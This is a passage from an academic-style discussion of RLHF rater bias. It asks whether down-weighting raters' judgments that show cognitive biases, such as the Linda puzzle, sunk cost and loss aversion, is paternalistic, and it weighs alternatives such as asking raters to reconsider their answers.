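The case for better survey design is strong in principle, but D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. Such a reading can reveal poor disclosure, but it can't show how much a chatbot would improve with better-designed ratings.

### Is it paternalistic to override a rater?

Lowering the weight of a biased judgment means a language model partly overrules what a person said they preferred. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may be useful to people, but developers shouldn't unthinkingly pass them on to systems whose answers others may accept with little question.

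This reply works well in cases like the Linda puzzle. A rater who says that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller has broken a rule of probability, and would probably want to correct the mistake.

The reply is weaker when there is no agreed right answer. Suppose raters compare two responses to the owner of a failing family business. One advises closing now, and the other supports staying open for another year so that long-serving staff have time to find work. A judge looking for the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it, might give less weight to every vote for staying open. But those raters may care about loyalty to the staff, and no psychological experiment can show this is a mistake.

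Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between treating raters as an extension of the system's designers, as a source of evidence, and as an authority. It makes sense to discount unreliable evidence if raters are providing evidence about a fact, but if they have the authority to decide how a chatbot should balance loyalty against money, discounting their votes takes away some of that authority.

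Researchers disagree about which tendencies are errors. Horter and colleagues include people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains among the habits that can distort their stated preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat it as part of how people value outcomes, and developers can build it into the KTO objective. Ratings alone can't settle this, because deciding what counts as an error requires an assumption from outside the data.

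Horter and colleagues also assume that each biased choice reflects an underlying true preference, but on questions of value, some raters may have no settled preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving how developers ask the question when raters form a view on the spot, and using methods that represent disagreement when people have real but conflicting values.

Developers could also return a suspect comparison to the rater, explain the possible mistake and ask whether they want to change their answer. Someone who misjudged the Linda puzzle could correct their answer, while someone who cares about loyalty could keep theirs. The explanation would have to be neutral, or it could introduce a new bias.
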